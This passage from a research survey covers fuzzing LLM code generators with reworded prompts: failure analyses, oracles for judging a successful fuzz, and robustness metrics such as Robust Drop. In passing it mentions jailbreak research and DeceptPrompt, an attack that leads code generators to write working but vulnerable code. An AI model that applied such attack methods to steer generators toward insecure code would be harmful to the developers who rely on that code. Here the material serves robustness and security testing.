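Two software developers read the plans and programs behind the same 150 failures and sorted the failures by cause, with high agreement (0.88). They attributed 23 failures (15.3%) to faulty logic in the plan and 113 (75.3%) to what Lyu and colleagues call the planner-coder gap, in which the plan was logically correct but the coder misread it and the tester did not fix the program.

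About a third of these 113 failures involved a central concept that the plan had not explained, such as "duplicates". In another 22%, the coder left out a condition. For one HumanEval problem, the plan was to multiply the signs of a list of numbers and add up the numbers. The task also requires special treatment of zero, but the plan didn't include this explicitly, and the coder omitted the check. Other failures came from edge cases such as an empty string (20%), complicated logic (16%) and phrases such as "at least as much as" (10%).

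A bad plan is not always easy to tell from a misread one. "Remove all duplicates" is a poor summary of a task that requires deleting every copy, and many human programmers would also keep one, so a stricter reader could blame the planner. It is safer to conclude that information was lost between the request and the program than that the coder was at fault.

In *CAM*, Lyu and colleagues sampled 100 failures of MetaGPT and attributed 83 to flaws in what the agents had written along the way, such as a design that specified the wrong sorting algorithm. When they corrected these flaws by hand and ran the system again, it solved 78 of the 83. This is stronger evidence about causes than reading alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The result fits the view that failures come from plans, but seems to conflict with the finding that most plans were correct.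 Both can be true if a plan can be logically correct and still too vague to follow. The samples may also differ, since the failures in *CAM* did not have to come from reworded questions.

Neither analysis shows that dividing the work among agents makes a system more sensitive to wording. Showing this would require fuzzing the same models on their own with the same budget.

### Repairing the systems

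Lyu and colleagues also tried a two-part repair of the systems, which further tests their explanation. First, the system rewords the user's request in two other ways and divides its ten attempts among the three versions. Second, a new agent, the monitor, sits between the planner and the coder. It explains the central concepts and relational phrases in the plan, breaks complicated steps into smaller ones and works through three edge cases. After the coder finishes, the monitor checks the program against the expanded plan and can send it back once.

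Across the 36 combinations, the repaired systems solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the questions that fuzzing had made them fail. In total, they solved 512 of 860, or about 60%. For SCCG with GPT-3.5, the repair fixed 83.9% of the failures in the planner-coder gap and 57.1% of those due to faulty plans. It fixed none of the invalid cases. This is the desired result, because a system that correctly follows a changed request should still fail the old tests. Removing either the rewording or the monitor lowered the success rate.

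These figures probably overstate how well the repair works. The researchers assumed a success rate of zero for the unrepaired systems because those systems had already failed ten times, but another ten attempts might have solved a few of the questions. Rewording a harmful variant may also bring it back close to the original question, which the system could already solve. The monitor's instructions target the kinds of error the researchers had found by reading a sample of the failures. They say they set aside half of each dataset for fuzzing and half for repair to keep the two separate. But the repair results cover failures found by fuzzing, and the number of failures listed for HumanEval matches the drop on all 164 problems rather than on half of them.

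Fuzzing the repaired systems again is a better test because the fuzzer can search for new weaknesses. This second round found fewer failures in all three systems. The largest reduction was 85.7%, for PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval, but that was a drop from only 14 failures to 2. For SCCG, the reductions ranged from 28.6% to 53.8%. The repair made each attempt take about a quarter longer, for example 13.6 seconds instead of 10.9 for SCCG with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval.

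## What counts as a successful fuzz?

The "success rate" of perturbed prompts can refer to the model's success or the tester's. If a model writes correct code for 80 of 100 variants, someone measuring robustness may report a success rate of 80%, while someone measuring an attack may report 20%. From here on, a success, or fuzz success, is a variant that exposes a failure, and the pass rate is the share of variants that still lead to correct code.

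The number of successes also depends on the oracle. Testers use at least six definitions, each with its own kinds of mistakes.

| A fuzz succeeds if... | Oracle | Wrongly counts | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the program fails tests that the seed's program passed | Unit tests | Correct programs that fail a faulty test | Mistakes that no test covers |
| programs from equivalent prompts disagree | A comparison of their text or their outputs | Harmless differences | Mistakes that all the programs share |
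| a security tool flags the program | A static analyser, which reads code without running it | Safe code that looks like a known flaw | Flaws that match no known pattern |
| the program works and is vulnerable | Unit tests plus a security check | Safe code that the security check flags | Working, vulnerable code that either check misjudges |
| the program crashes or hangs | An error signal or a time limit | Slow but correct programs | Programs that finish with a wrong answer |
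| the model writes something it should refuse | A person or model that judges the output | Harmless code on a sensitive subject | Harmful code that the judge does not recognize |

A variant that accidentally changes the task can produce a false success under any of them.

### Tests that miss wrong programs

Unit tests are the most common oracle. Like ReCode, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) runs the original prompt's tests on programs generated from variants of that prompt. Its programs are in Java, C++ and JavaScript. A wrong program counts as correct if no test catches the mistake.

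In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed how often this happens with HumanEval. One problem asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which in Python does not keep its elements in order. The elements happened to come out in the right order for all of HumanEval's tests, so the program passed. It fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

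The researchers built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. It gives ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per problem. It then mutates these inputs by type, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote conditions to exclude invalid inputs. The reference solution supplies the correct outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 average includes four problems with more than 100 random checks each. On the extended benchmark, HumanEval+, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

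A fuzzer that relied on the original tests would have accepted about 145 problems as solved, although GPT-4's program was wrong for about 20 of them. These errors can make the count of successful fuzzes too low or too high. If a variant leads to another wrong program that passes the tests, the fuzzer misses a failure. If the new program fails, the fuzzer attributes the failure to the new wording, although the model had not solved the problem with the old wording either.

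The choice of tests in a benchmark matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a small set from their large one. A set of about 11 tests per problem ran the same branches of the reference solution as the full set, but GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it. On a set of about 14 tests per problem, chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its score on the full set.

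For weak models, the choice of tests may hardly matter. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong programs from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tended to fail on many inputs, so any one test worked about as well as another. A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes, which only a few inputs expose.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, still uses HumanEval+ to judge programs generated from differently worded prompts. Rabbi and colleagues translated the added tests into their three languages and found a Java function with much the same fault as ChatGPT's. It was supposed to return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order, but it passed the original test and failed on a list of negative numbers.

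Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, one of which rejected 12-31-1999 as a date. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests to 257 problems caught more of the wrong solutions on 120 of them, but also lowered the pass rate of solutions labelled correct on 134. Some of those solutions had bugs that the old tests had missed, and some of the new tests were invalid.

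According to *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), checking new tests against one correct solution is not enough, because that solution may return an answer even for an input the task rules out. The tester may also discard a valid test because a slow solution timed out on it.

Tests on realistic projects have similar gaps. SWE-bench asks models to fix real issues from GitHub projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect fixes that passed all the developers' tests. Some projects also had tests for coding conventions, so a working fix could still fail.

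### Comparing the text of completions

A tester without a reference answer can compare a model's outputs with one another. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that complete half-written functions. Its tool, CCTest, creates up to nine variants of each function. It may rename a variable, replace `a += b` with `a = a + b`, or insert a branch that never runs. The system completes the original and all the variants, and CCTest looks for completions that don't resemble the rest.

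CCTest measures the similarity of every pair of completions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and takes the median. A completion is an outlier, and counts as an error, if its similarity to at least *T* of the others is below that median. The tester chooses *T*, and fewer completions count as errors when it is higher.

The researchers ran CCTest on eight systems, including GitHub Copilot, with a total of 182,464 prompts. They switched off random sampling in every system except Copilot, for which they took the top suggestion. For each value of *T*, they read 800 flagged completions and decided whether each was a real outlier.

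| *T* | Completions flagged | Share of all prompts | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169,691 | 93.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 145,655 | 79.8% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 116,858 | 64.0% | 53.6% |
| 7 | 78,802 | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| 9 | 33,540 | 18.4% | 86.1% |

The same completions give a success rate of 93% or 18%, depending on one setting. Li and colleagues use that setting's strictest value for their headline figure.

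The rule also compares completions with the median for the same seed, not with a fixed standard. If nine completions are identical and the tenth differs by one word, the tenth is an outlier, so a very consistent system can be assigned errors for trivial differences. Such cases made up 59% of the 111 false alarms at *T* = 9. In another 26%, the completions all differed so much that there was no typical completion to compare them with.

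Li and colleagues report that the strictest setting found 86.8% of the real outliers, but this figure is probably too high. They calculated it from equal-sized samples of flagged and unflagged completions, although there were more than four times as many unflagged completions overall. At this setting, readers found 104 real outliers in the unflagged sample. If that sample contained 800 completions, as the totals suggest, weighting each sample by the size of its group lowers the figure to about 60%.

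The readers judged only whether a completion stood out, so a real outlier may still be correct. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that completion tools assist programmers, who can easily fix a small arithmetic slip. But they share Chen and colleagues' objection to comparing code with a reference text, and that objection also weakens the case for comparing completions with each other.

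About 9% of the outliers at *T* = 9 came from the unaltered seed prompt, so no particular variant counts as the successful fuzz in those cases.

### Adding a detail that is already true

*COCO* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that adds to the prompt instead of rewording it. The tool has the model write a program from the original prompt, then adds a sentence that is already true of that program. If the program contains a for loop, the new sentence may be "The code is implemented with a for loop." If it defines no classes, the sentence may state that. Since the first program already meets the added requirement, a robust model should respond to the new prompt with a program that behaves the same way.

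COCO runs the new prompt and records an inconsistency in any of three cases:

- The new program has a syntax error and the first one did not.
- The two programs pass different numbers of tests.
- The feature named in the prompt is missing from the new program.

The researchers tested eight systems on HumanEval, on APPS (problems from coding websites), or on both. They used all 164 HumanEval problems and checked the results on 150 from APPS, giving 1,570 system-problem pairs. COCO found an inconsistency in 1,096 of them (about 70%). Test results differed in 978 pairs, a feature was missing in 420, and there was a syntax error in 211. The two checks that need no tests therefore added only 118 cases, so COCO depends on a test suite more than its design suggests.

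COCO's main advantage is that its variants rarely change the task. Yan and colleagues compared it with PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model, and with translation into another language and back. On HumanEval, 57% of PEGASUS's variants and 12% of the translated ones changed the task. One translation turned the variable name `arr` into "stop". COCO's false alarm rate was 1.3%. All of its false alarms came from the check for missing features, because a program can drop a for loop and still do the same thing. After the researchers removed the false alarms by hand, COCO had found about twice as many inconsistencies as translation, though it also had more chances because it could try several added sentences per problem.

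The second check counts any change in the number of tests passed, whether up or down. If the first program passes six of ten tests and the new one passes all ten, COCO records an inconsistency, even though the added sentence helped. This is reasonable for a study of stability, but someone looking for prompts that break a model would not count it as a successful fuzz. The check also misses cases where the two programs fail the same number of tests but not the same ones.

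### Comparing what the programs do

Comparing programs by their outputs avoids penalizing harmless differences in style. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase the description in each HumanEval prompt, leaving the function header and examples unchanged. GPT-4 then wrote one program from the original prompt and one from each paraphrase. Wang and Zhu ran all the programs on 20 inputs generated by a version of AFL for Python. They reported an error if more than half of the paraphrase programs gave a different output from the original program on at least one input.

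GPT-4 wrote 24 wrong programs for the 164 original prompts. With five prompts, the method found 18 of the wrong programs and raised 12 false alarms. When any disagreement, rather than a majority, triggered an error report, the method found 20, but only 37% of its reports were right. With the original prompt repeated instead of paraphrased, it found 14. Paraphrasing therefore seems to help, although the difference of four programs could partly be chance.

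The six misses came mainly from paraphrases that were too similar. One problem is to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Its paraphrases made small wording changes, such as replacing "total number" with "total amount", and GPT-4 made the same mistake each time.

Many of the false alarms came from paraphrases that resembled each other but differed from the original. For the HumanEval problem about repeated elements, one paraphrase asks the model to "eliminate any duplicate integers," which suggests keeping one copy of each. Wang and Zhu attribute this false alarm to the similarity of the paraphrases, but the change in meaning is a simpler explanation.

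Wang and Zhu's goal also differs from a fuzzer's, because they want to know whether the *original* program is wrong. If it is right and most of the programs generated from the paraphrases are wrong, they get a false alarm. In fuzzing, the same result counts as several successes, provided that the paraphrases are sound.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what a disagreement can prove. They drew several programs from one prompt, without paraphrasing, and considered the chance that two of them give different outputs on a random input. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

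$$P(\text{two programs disagree}) \le 2 \times P(\text{a program is wrong})$$

where both probabilities refer to a random input. The same reasoning applies to a seed and a variant. If their programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, but the disagreement does not show how much of the error belongs to the variant. If nearly all of it belongs to the seed, the rewording has improved the code.

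The proof assumes that each input has only one right output. The Fibonacci request violates this assumption because it doesn't specify the starting number, so two reasonable programs may return different outputs for the same input.

Agreement among the programs proves much less than disagreement does. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, generating ten programs per task. On average, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where a model had made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. When all the programs for an MBPP task agreed, they were still wrong on 19% of inputs on average. The method misses more errors at low temperatures because the programs are more alike. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it detected 54% of the tasks with errors at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at 1.

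### Security flags

A tester who looks for insecure code needs an oracle other than ordinary unit tests, commonly a static analyser such as SpotBugs or SonarQube. Wang and Zhu explain that these tools search code for hundreds of known bug patterns. One is a database query built by joining pieces of text. If a user supplies one of the pieces, an attacker can type text that the database will run as a command (an SQL injection).

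An analyser may also flag a query built entirely from values fixed in the program, which no attacker can influence. Conversely, it may flag nothing in a function that shows an invoice to anyone who enters its number, because the code matches no bad pattern. The function doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the person asking, but only some tasks require that check.

Even a fairly accurate analyser can produce mostly false successes if few programs are vulnerable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a security hole and the analyser flags 70 of those, along with 10% of the 900 safe ones. It then reports 160 successes, of which 90, or 56%, are false.

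These errors do not necessarily cancel out when a tester compares variants with their seeds. A new wording may lead the model to move a query into a separate function, where the analyser can no longer trace the user's input, so the flag disappears even though the vulnerability remains. To confirm a success, the tester can attack the program in a sandbox or ask a specialist to read it.

Some testers also require the vulnerable program to work, as does DeceptPrompt, an attack on code generators. This definition is closer to the practical danger, because a developer is more likely to notice and discard a program that fails its tests. The tester has to apply both checks to the same program, because if 80% of programs work and 40% are vulnerable, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

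### Crashes and hangs

AFL's oracle, which detects crashes and hangs, also works on generated programs, as in SAFuzz. However, it misses most of the mistakes that strong models make on small problems. All the faulty GPT-4 programs that Wang and Zhu observed ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, so the oracle would have caught none of them.

Hangs can be a serious problem with harder tasks. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, the researchers could not finish timing the programs two of their models wrote for competition problems because the programs kept hanging a 64-core machine.

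A time limit cannot distinguish an endless loop from a slow but correct program. How a program fails also depends on the input. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* reports that some programs gave a wrong answer on one set of tests but crashed or timed out on another.

### One function, different verdicts

An example from Yan and colleagues shows how far the definitions can diverge. A HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the magnitudes of the integers in a list, multiplied by the product of their signs (1, −1 or 0). For [1, 2, 2, −4], the magnitudes add up to 9 and the signs multiply to −1, so the answer is −9. For an empty list, the function should return `None`. Copilot solved the original problem. After COCO had added the sentence about a for loop, Copilot wrote this function (with the names slightly changed):

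```python
def signed_sum(arr):
    if len(arr) == 0:
        return None
    product = 1
    total = 0
    for i in arr:
        product *= i
        total += abs(i)
    return product * total
```

The generated code multiplies the numbers themselves instead of their signs, so it returns −16 × 9 = −144. It still gives the right answer for any list that contains a zero or consists only of 1s and −1s, and it passed 70% of the tests.

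In a hypothetical second case, the verdicts are almost reversed. The prompt is for a function that looks up a user by name in a database. The seed's program passes the name to the database safely, while the variant's program inserts it directly into the query text.

| Definition | Signed sum | User lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Fails tests that the seed's program passed | Yes | No, if the tests use ordinary names |
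| Behaves differently from the seed's program | Yes | Only on unusual names |
| Is an outlier in its text | Depends on the other completions | Depends on the other completions |
| Triggers a security tool | No | Probably |
| Works and is vulnerable | No | Yes |
| Crashes or hangs | No | Only on a name such as O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the query |
| Contains something the model should refuse | No | No |

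The verdicts also depend on the tests. If the suite for the signed sum contained only the lists [], [0, 1] and [1, −1], the function would pass and the fuzz would fail. If the suite for the user lookup contained an attack, the program would fail and the fuzz would succeed.

### Borderline outcomes

A different but correct program should not count as a fuzz success when testing whether the model writes working code. It may count in a study of consistency, since a developer who regenerates a function may not want an unfamiliar design each time. It should also count if the program lacks a feature that the prompt explicitly requested. For example, if a teacher asks for a for loop, a recursive program is wrong even if it passes the tests. Yan and colleagues instead removed such cases as false alarms.

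Refusals need their own category because they are a different fault from wrong programs, and more caution about security could increase refusals while reducing insecure code. If a harmless seed led to a working program and its rewording leads to a refusal, it makes sense to count a failure, since the user no longer gets the program. In jailbreak research, where the request itself is harmful, a refusal means the attack has failed.

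An empty output may come from the model or from the service around it. Li and colleagues got 58 empty outputs from 182,464 prompts and reported them separately from the outliers. Copilot produced 41 of the 58, although it had the fewest outliers of the eight systems. Li and colleagues suspect that Copilot returns nothing when it cannot produce valid code or has little confidence in the result. If so, scoring empty outputs as harmless would favor a system that returns nothing when its confidence is low, while scoring them as wrong code would count errors in code that was never generated. A lost connection can also produce an empty output, so the tester should resend the prompt before scoring it.

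A failure should not count as a successful fuzz if the prompt asked for it. Some SAFuzz variants, for example, push the model towards a bug. A program that follows those instructions may fail the seed's tests, but the variant no longer describes the same program as the seed. Such prompts can show whether a model warns its user about a bad instruction, but the oracle then has to check the reply for a warning as well as the code for a fault.

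## How is the success rate calculated?

Once an oracle has judged every program, the tester has to turn the verdicts into a rate. Suppose a tester takes ten problems, makes five variants of each and has the model write one program per prompt. This produces 10 programs from seeds and 50 from variants, with these results:

| Number of problems | Program from the seed | Programs from the five variants |
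|---|---|---|
| 5 | Passes | All pass |
| 2 | Passes | One fails |
| 1 | Passes | Three fail |
| 1 | Fails | One passes |
| 1 | Fails | All fail |

The model solves 80% of the problems from their seeds. The same results yield very different figures for the effect of rewording:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on variants | 36 of 50 variants | 72% | A typical user's experience |
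| Relative degradation | (80 − 72) / 80 | 10% | The average loss compared with the seeds |
| Fuzz successes per variant | 5 of the 40 variants of solved seeds | 12.5% | The yield of a search |
| Partial pass rate | 7 of 10 problems pass on at least three variants | 70% | Whether most wordings work |
| Robust pass rate | 5 of 10 problems pass on all variants | 50% | A guarantee for the tested wordings |
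| Robust Drop | (80 − 50) / 80 | 37.5% | The worst-case loss compared with the seeds |
| Robust Relative | (3 + 1) / 10 | 40% | How often wording can change the verdict |

### Averaging over the variants

The average pass rate comes closest to what users would notice if they take the first answer. *CREME* (2025), which describes a way to make a model more robust by editing its internals, uses pass@1 for this reason.

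Researchers often divide the loss by the score on the seeds, so that they can compare models with different starting points. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, call the result relative degradation:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{S - V}{S}$$

Here *S* is the model's pass@k on the seeds and *V* is its pass@k on the variants. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the model fails on every variant. In the example, the drop from 80% to 72% is eight percentage points, or 10% of the original score.

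A model's relative degradation can improve because the model does worse on the seeds. If it scores 40% on the seeds and 32% on the variants, its relative degradation is 20%. If the seed score falls to 38% and the variant score stays at 32%, relative degradation improves to about 16%. Liu, Foundjem and their team found that training models on perturbed prompts usually reduced relative degradation by about 4% to 6%, but also usually lowered pass@1 by 1% to 3% compared with training on clean prompts. Readers need both pass rates to tell how much of such an improvement comes from handling the variants better.

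The average also depends on which variants the tester includes. One alteration in ReCode capitalizes each character of the description with a probability of 35%, as in "WriTe a fUnctiOn to find All woRds". Most of the annotators Wang and colleagues asked considered this possible in practice but rare. A simple average would give it the same weight as a common typo. To estimate what users experience, a tester would have to weight each alteration by how often people write that way.

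### Requiring every variant to pass

A company that runs a code generator without supervision may want to know whether any ordinary wording will break it. Wang and colleagues designed three measures for this purpose. The simplest is Robust Pass, the robust pass rate. With one program per variant, it is

$$\text{RP}_s@1 = \frac{\text{number of problems solved on all } s \text{ variants}}{N}$$

where *s* is the number of variants per problem and *N* is the number of problems. In the example, it is 5/10, or 50%.

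If the tester generates *n* programs from each variant, Wang and colleagues group them into rounds. Round 1 contains the first program from every variant, round 2 contains the second, and so on. They count the number of rounds *r* in which all *s* programs are correct, and put this number into the formula for pass@k:

$$\text{RP}_s@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-r(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

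The sum runs over all problems *x*. If a model gets every variant of a problem right in three of ten rounds, that problem adds 0.3 to the sum for *k* = 1.

The grouping is arbitrary, which can distort the result when *k* is larger than 1. Suppose a problem has two variants and the model generates two programs for each. If it solves one variant only in round 1 and the other only in round 2, no round is fully correct and the problem scores zero, even though the model solved each variant within two attempts. If the correct programs were in the same round, the problem would score 1 for *k* = 2. Wang and colleagues avoid this issue in their main results by generating one program per variant with greedy decoding.

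A larger *k* makes sense when automated checks can pick out a correct program. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) set *k* to 5 when they use Robust Pass for a system that translates C into Rust. The system compiles each translation and compares its behaviour with the original program on many inputs, so it can usually recognize a good translation among five. A user without such checks would have to find the correct program by hand.

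Robust Drop compares the worst case with the score on the seeds:

$$\text{Robust Drop}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

The success rate is calculated like relative degradation, except that it uses the robust pass rate instead of the average score on the variants. This is why the example gives 37.5% instead of 10%.

Robust Relative also counts changes for the better. For one program per prompt, it is

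$$\text{Robust Relative}_s@1 = \frac{L + G}{N}$$

Here *L* is the number of losses, problems that the model solves from the seed but fails from at least one variant. *G* is the number of gains, problems that it fails from the seed but solves from at least one variant. The example has three losses and one gain among ten problems, so the success rate is 40%. When the model generates several programs per prompt, Wang and colleagues apply the pass@k formula to the losses and gains separately and add the results.

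The researchers count gains because a robust model should not depend on a lucky wording. Gains can also cancel out losses in Robust Drop. When they put the descriptions in HumanEval into the past tense, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 of the 164 problems, as many as before, so its Robust Drop was zero. But its Robust Relative was 7.3%, or 12 problems, of which six were losses and six were gains. In the future tense, the model solved 51 problems, for a Robust Drop of −2%.

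The choice of measure can change which model looks most robust. These are ReCode's results for three models on all the altered descriptions in HumanEval, with the pass rates converted into numbers of problems:

| Model | Solved from the seed | Solved on every variant | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 50 | 21 | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 38 | 20 | 47.4% | 20.7% |
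| GPT-J-6B | 20 | 6 | 70.0% | 11.0% |

Each of the three models scores best on one measure. The largest solves the most problems on every variant, but only one more than the 2B model, which loses a smaller share of the problems it solved from the seeds. GPT-J has the lowest Robust Relative mainly because it solves so few problems. A model that never wrote a correct program would score zero, the best possible value. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures. Reports should also include the number of problems solved from the seeds.

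### Requiring only some variants to pass

Under the strict rule, failing one of a problem's five variants counts the same as failing all five. Rabbi and colleagues therefore also report a partial pass rate, in which a problem counts as solved if at least *t* of its *s* variants pass, with *t* = 3 and *s* = 5.

The success rate depends heavily on how many variants of an altered description must pass. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which the paper calls QwenCode, solved 55% of the Java problems from the original descriptions. With altered descriptions, it solved 27% when all five variants had to pass and 47% when three were enough, which are relative drops of 52% and 14%.

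The lenient rule can make a model look more reliable than it is. If each variant independently has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that at least three of five pass is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.8^{\,j}\,0.2^{\,5-j} \approx 0.94$$

A user who tries one wording still faces a 20% risk of failure. Partial pass rates can exceed the score on the seeds. After changes to the layout of half-written Java programs, QwenCode's partial pass rate was 81%, compared with 77% for the original layout. The new layout may not have helped, because requiring three passes out of five allows for occasional failures, whereas the original prompt had only one attempt.

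### Dividing by variants, seeds or queries

The success rate depends on which variants the tester counts. In the example, 14 of the 50 variants lead to wrong programs, or 28%. But nine of those 14 belong to two problems that the model could not solve even with the original prompts, so they reveal no new weakness. Leaving out these two problems gives 5 failures in 40 variants, or 12.5%. If the tester includes them, a model that is bad at programming will seem very sensitive to wording.

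Dividing by seeds shows how widespread the weakness is. The five successes come from three of the eight solved problems, so the rate per seed is 37.5%. This equals Robust Drop here only because the model never solves every variant of a problem whose seed prompt it failed. Jailbreak researchers can likewise calculate an attack success rate per attempt or per harmful request.

For a search, the most informative denominator is often the number of queries, meaning requests to the model. The whole example takes 60 queries, 10 for the seeds and 50 for the variants, and finds three breakable problems, or 5 per 100 queries. If the tester runs the seeds first and skips the variants of the two unsolved ones, the total falls to 50 queries and the yield rises to 6 per 100. The higher yield comes from a more efficient search, since the model is the same.

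The stopping rule also changes the rates. Suppose the tester moves to the next seed after the first successful variant. The problem with three failures breaks on its first variant, and the two with one failure each break on their third. The tester now runs 32 variants instead of 40 and records three successes instead of five. The rate per variant falls from 12.5% to 9.4%, while the yield rises from 6 to 7.1 broken problems per 100 queries.

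A stricter definition of success also takes more queries. In the fuzzer that Lyu and colleagues built, a success requires ten failed attempts, so each success takes at least ten runs of the system under test. Each run may involve several calls to the underlying model, as well as calls to the model that writes the variants. Any figure for successes per query therefore needs a definition of "query", and the number of tokens may be a fairer way to compare different kinds of systems.

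### Why more variants make the worst case worse

Adding a variant can never raise the robust pass rate for a given set of results, because a problem counts as passed only if it passes every variant. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of variants per alteration from one to ten for CodeGen-16B-mono, Robust Drop and Robust Relative both grew, then began to level off. The effect was strongest for descriptions and code syntax, where random changes can produce many different variants. Since the amount of evaluation grows in proportion to the number of variants, they recommend five as a compromise.

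The ten-problem example shows the same effect if the tester uses fewer of the five variants. For a problem with *m* variants, of which *c* pass, the chance that *s* variants picked at random all pass is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{s}}{\binom{m}{s}}$$

A problem that passes on four of five variants has a 60% chance of passing on both of two variants chosen at random. Averaged over the ten problems, the chance of passing on every chosen variant is 72% with one variant (the average pass rate), 63% with two, 58% with three, 54% with four and 50% with all five (the robust pass rate).

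How fast the curve falls depends on whether failures are spread across many problems or concentrated in a few. If each variant passes independently with probability *p*, all *s* variants pass with probability *p*ˢ. With *p* = 0.95 and *s* = 5, that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the model would fail at least one variant of about 23% of the problems.

Real failures are not independent, because some problems are harder than others. With 100 problems and five variants each, an average pass rate of 95% means that 25 of the 500 programs fail. If each failure is on a different problem, the robust pass rate is 75%. If the failures are all on the same five problems, it is 95%. In general, with *s* variants per problem and an average pass rate of *p*, the robust pass rate is at most *p* and at least 1 − *s*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative.

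The table compares two imaginary models with the same average pass rate. Model A has a 95% chance of passing any variant of any problem. Model B always passes half of the problems and has a 90% chance of passing each variant of the rest.

| Variants per problem | Robust pass rate, model A | Robust pass rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
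| 38 | 14% | 51% |

Model B's rate levels off near 50% because half of its problems never fail. The same pattern means that a search finds fewer new failures as it adds variants. The first five variants per seed break about 20 of every 100 problems, whereas going from 20 to 38 variants breaks only about five more.

ReCode's results look more like model B's. Applied one at a time to HumanEval descriptions, the ten alterations produced Robust Drops between −2% and 42% for CodeGen-16B-mono. Seven of them are random, with five variants each, and the other three always produce the same text, so the model must pass 38 variants of a problem to withstand all ten. By that standard, the Robust Drop was 58%, which left 42% of the original score. If each alteration had broken its share of problems independently of the others, only about 5% would have remained, so the alterations must often have broken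 the same problems.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found similar clustering in newer models on a related task, predicting the output of a short program. They changed each program's input ten times, so the right answer could change too. GPT-5.2 averaged 79.6% on the changed inputs and got all ten right for 56.1% of the programs, compared with about 10% if failures were independent. GPT-5 Nano averaged 96.6% and got all ten right for 82.8%, compared with 71% under independence. The power formula assumes independence, so it tends to exaggerate the decline, but even a model with a very high average can fall well short of getting every input right for every program.

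A robust pass rate also applies only to the variants that the tester tried. A model that passes on five variants of a problem may still fail on a sixth.

### Comparing rates from different papers

Papers can use the name "Robust Drop" for different calculations. Wang and colleagues count a problem as passed overall only if the model passes under every alteration to the description, which gives CodeGen-16B-mono a Robust Drop of 58%. Averaging the ten separate Robust Drops would give 24%. Rabbi and colleagues also report a Robust Drop, but their overall figures appear to be averages. QwenCode's overall robust pass rate for Java descriptions is 27%, higher than its 16% for synonym substitution alone, which would be impossible if a problem had to pass under every alteration.

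Spiess and colleagues define Robust Drop in yet another way, as the average score on changed inputs minus the original score. By their formula, GPT-5.2 has a Robust Drop of −19.5 percentage points. ReCode's formula would give a drop of 43% for the same results.

Studies that use five variants of each prompt can differ in how they handle a perturbation that always produces the same text, such as putting the description into the past tense. Wang and colleagues test that text once, with greedy decoding. Rabbi and colleagues keep five identical copies and generate a program from each at a temperature of 0.2, so their strict rule partly tests whether the model solves the same prompt five times in a row.

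Papers would be easier to compare if they included the verdict for each seed and variant, since other researchers could then calculate any of these rates. If one study used ten random variants per problem and another used five, researchers could also use the formula for picking variants at random to estimate the first study's result with five variants. They would still have to check that both studies used similar problems, alterations and tests.

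This conversion does not work for a steered search, because the fuzzer chooses later variants based on earlier results. A paper about such a search should state its total budget, the number of programs per variant, the limit on attempts per seed and the stopping rule. It should also give the number of broken seeds at several points, such as after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. A fuzzer that breaks 30 seeds in its first 1,000 queries may be more useful than one that breaks 40 in 10,000, although the second has the higher final success rate.

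## How much of a success rate is chance?

A code generator can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same prompt. A fuzzer that tries many variants will therefore record some failures that the change in wording did not cause. The number of these failures depends on how often the system solves the unaltered question, how many attempts each variant gets and how many variants the fuzzer tries.

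### Why the same prompt gets different verdicts

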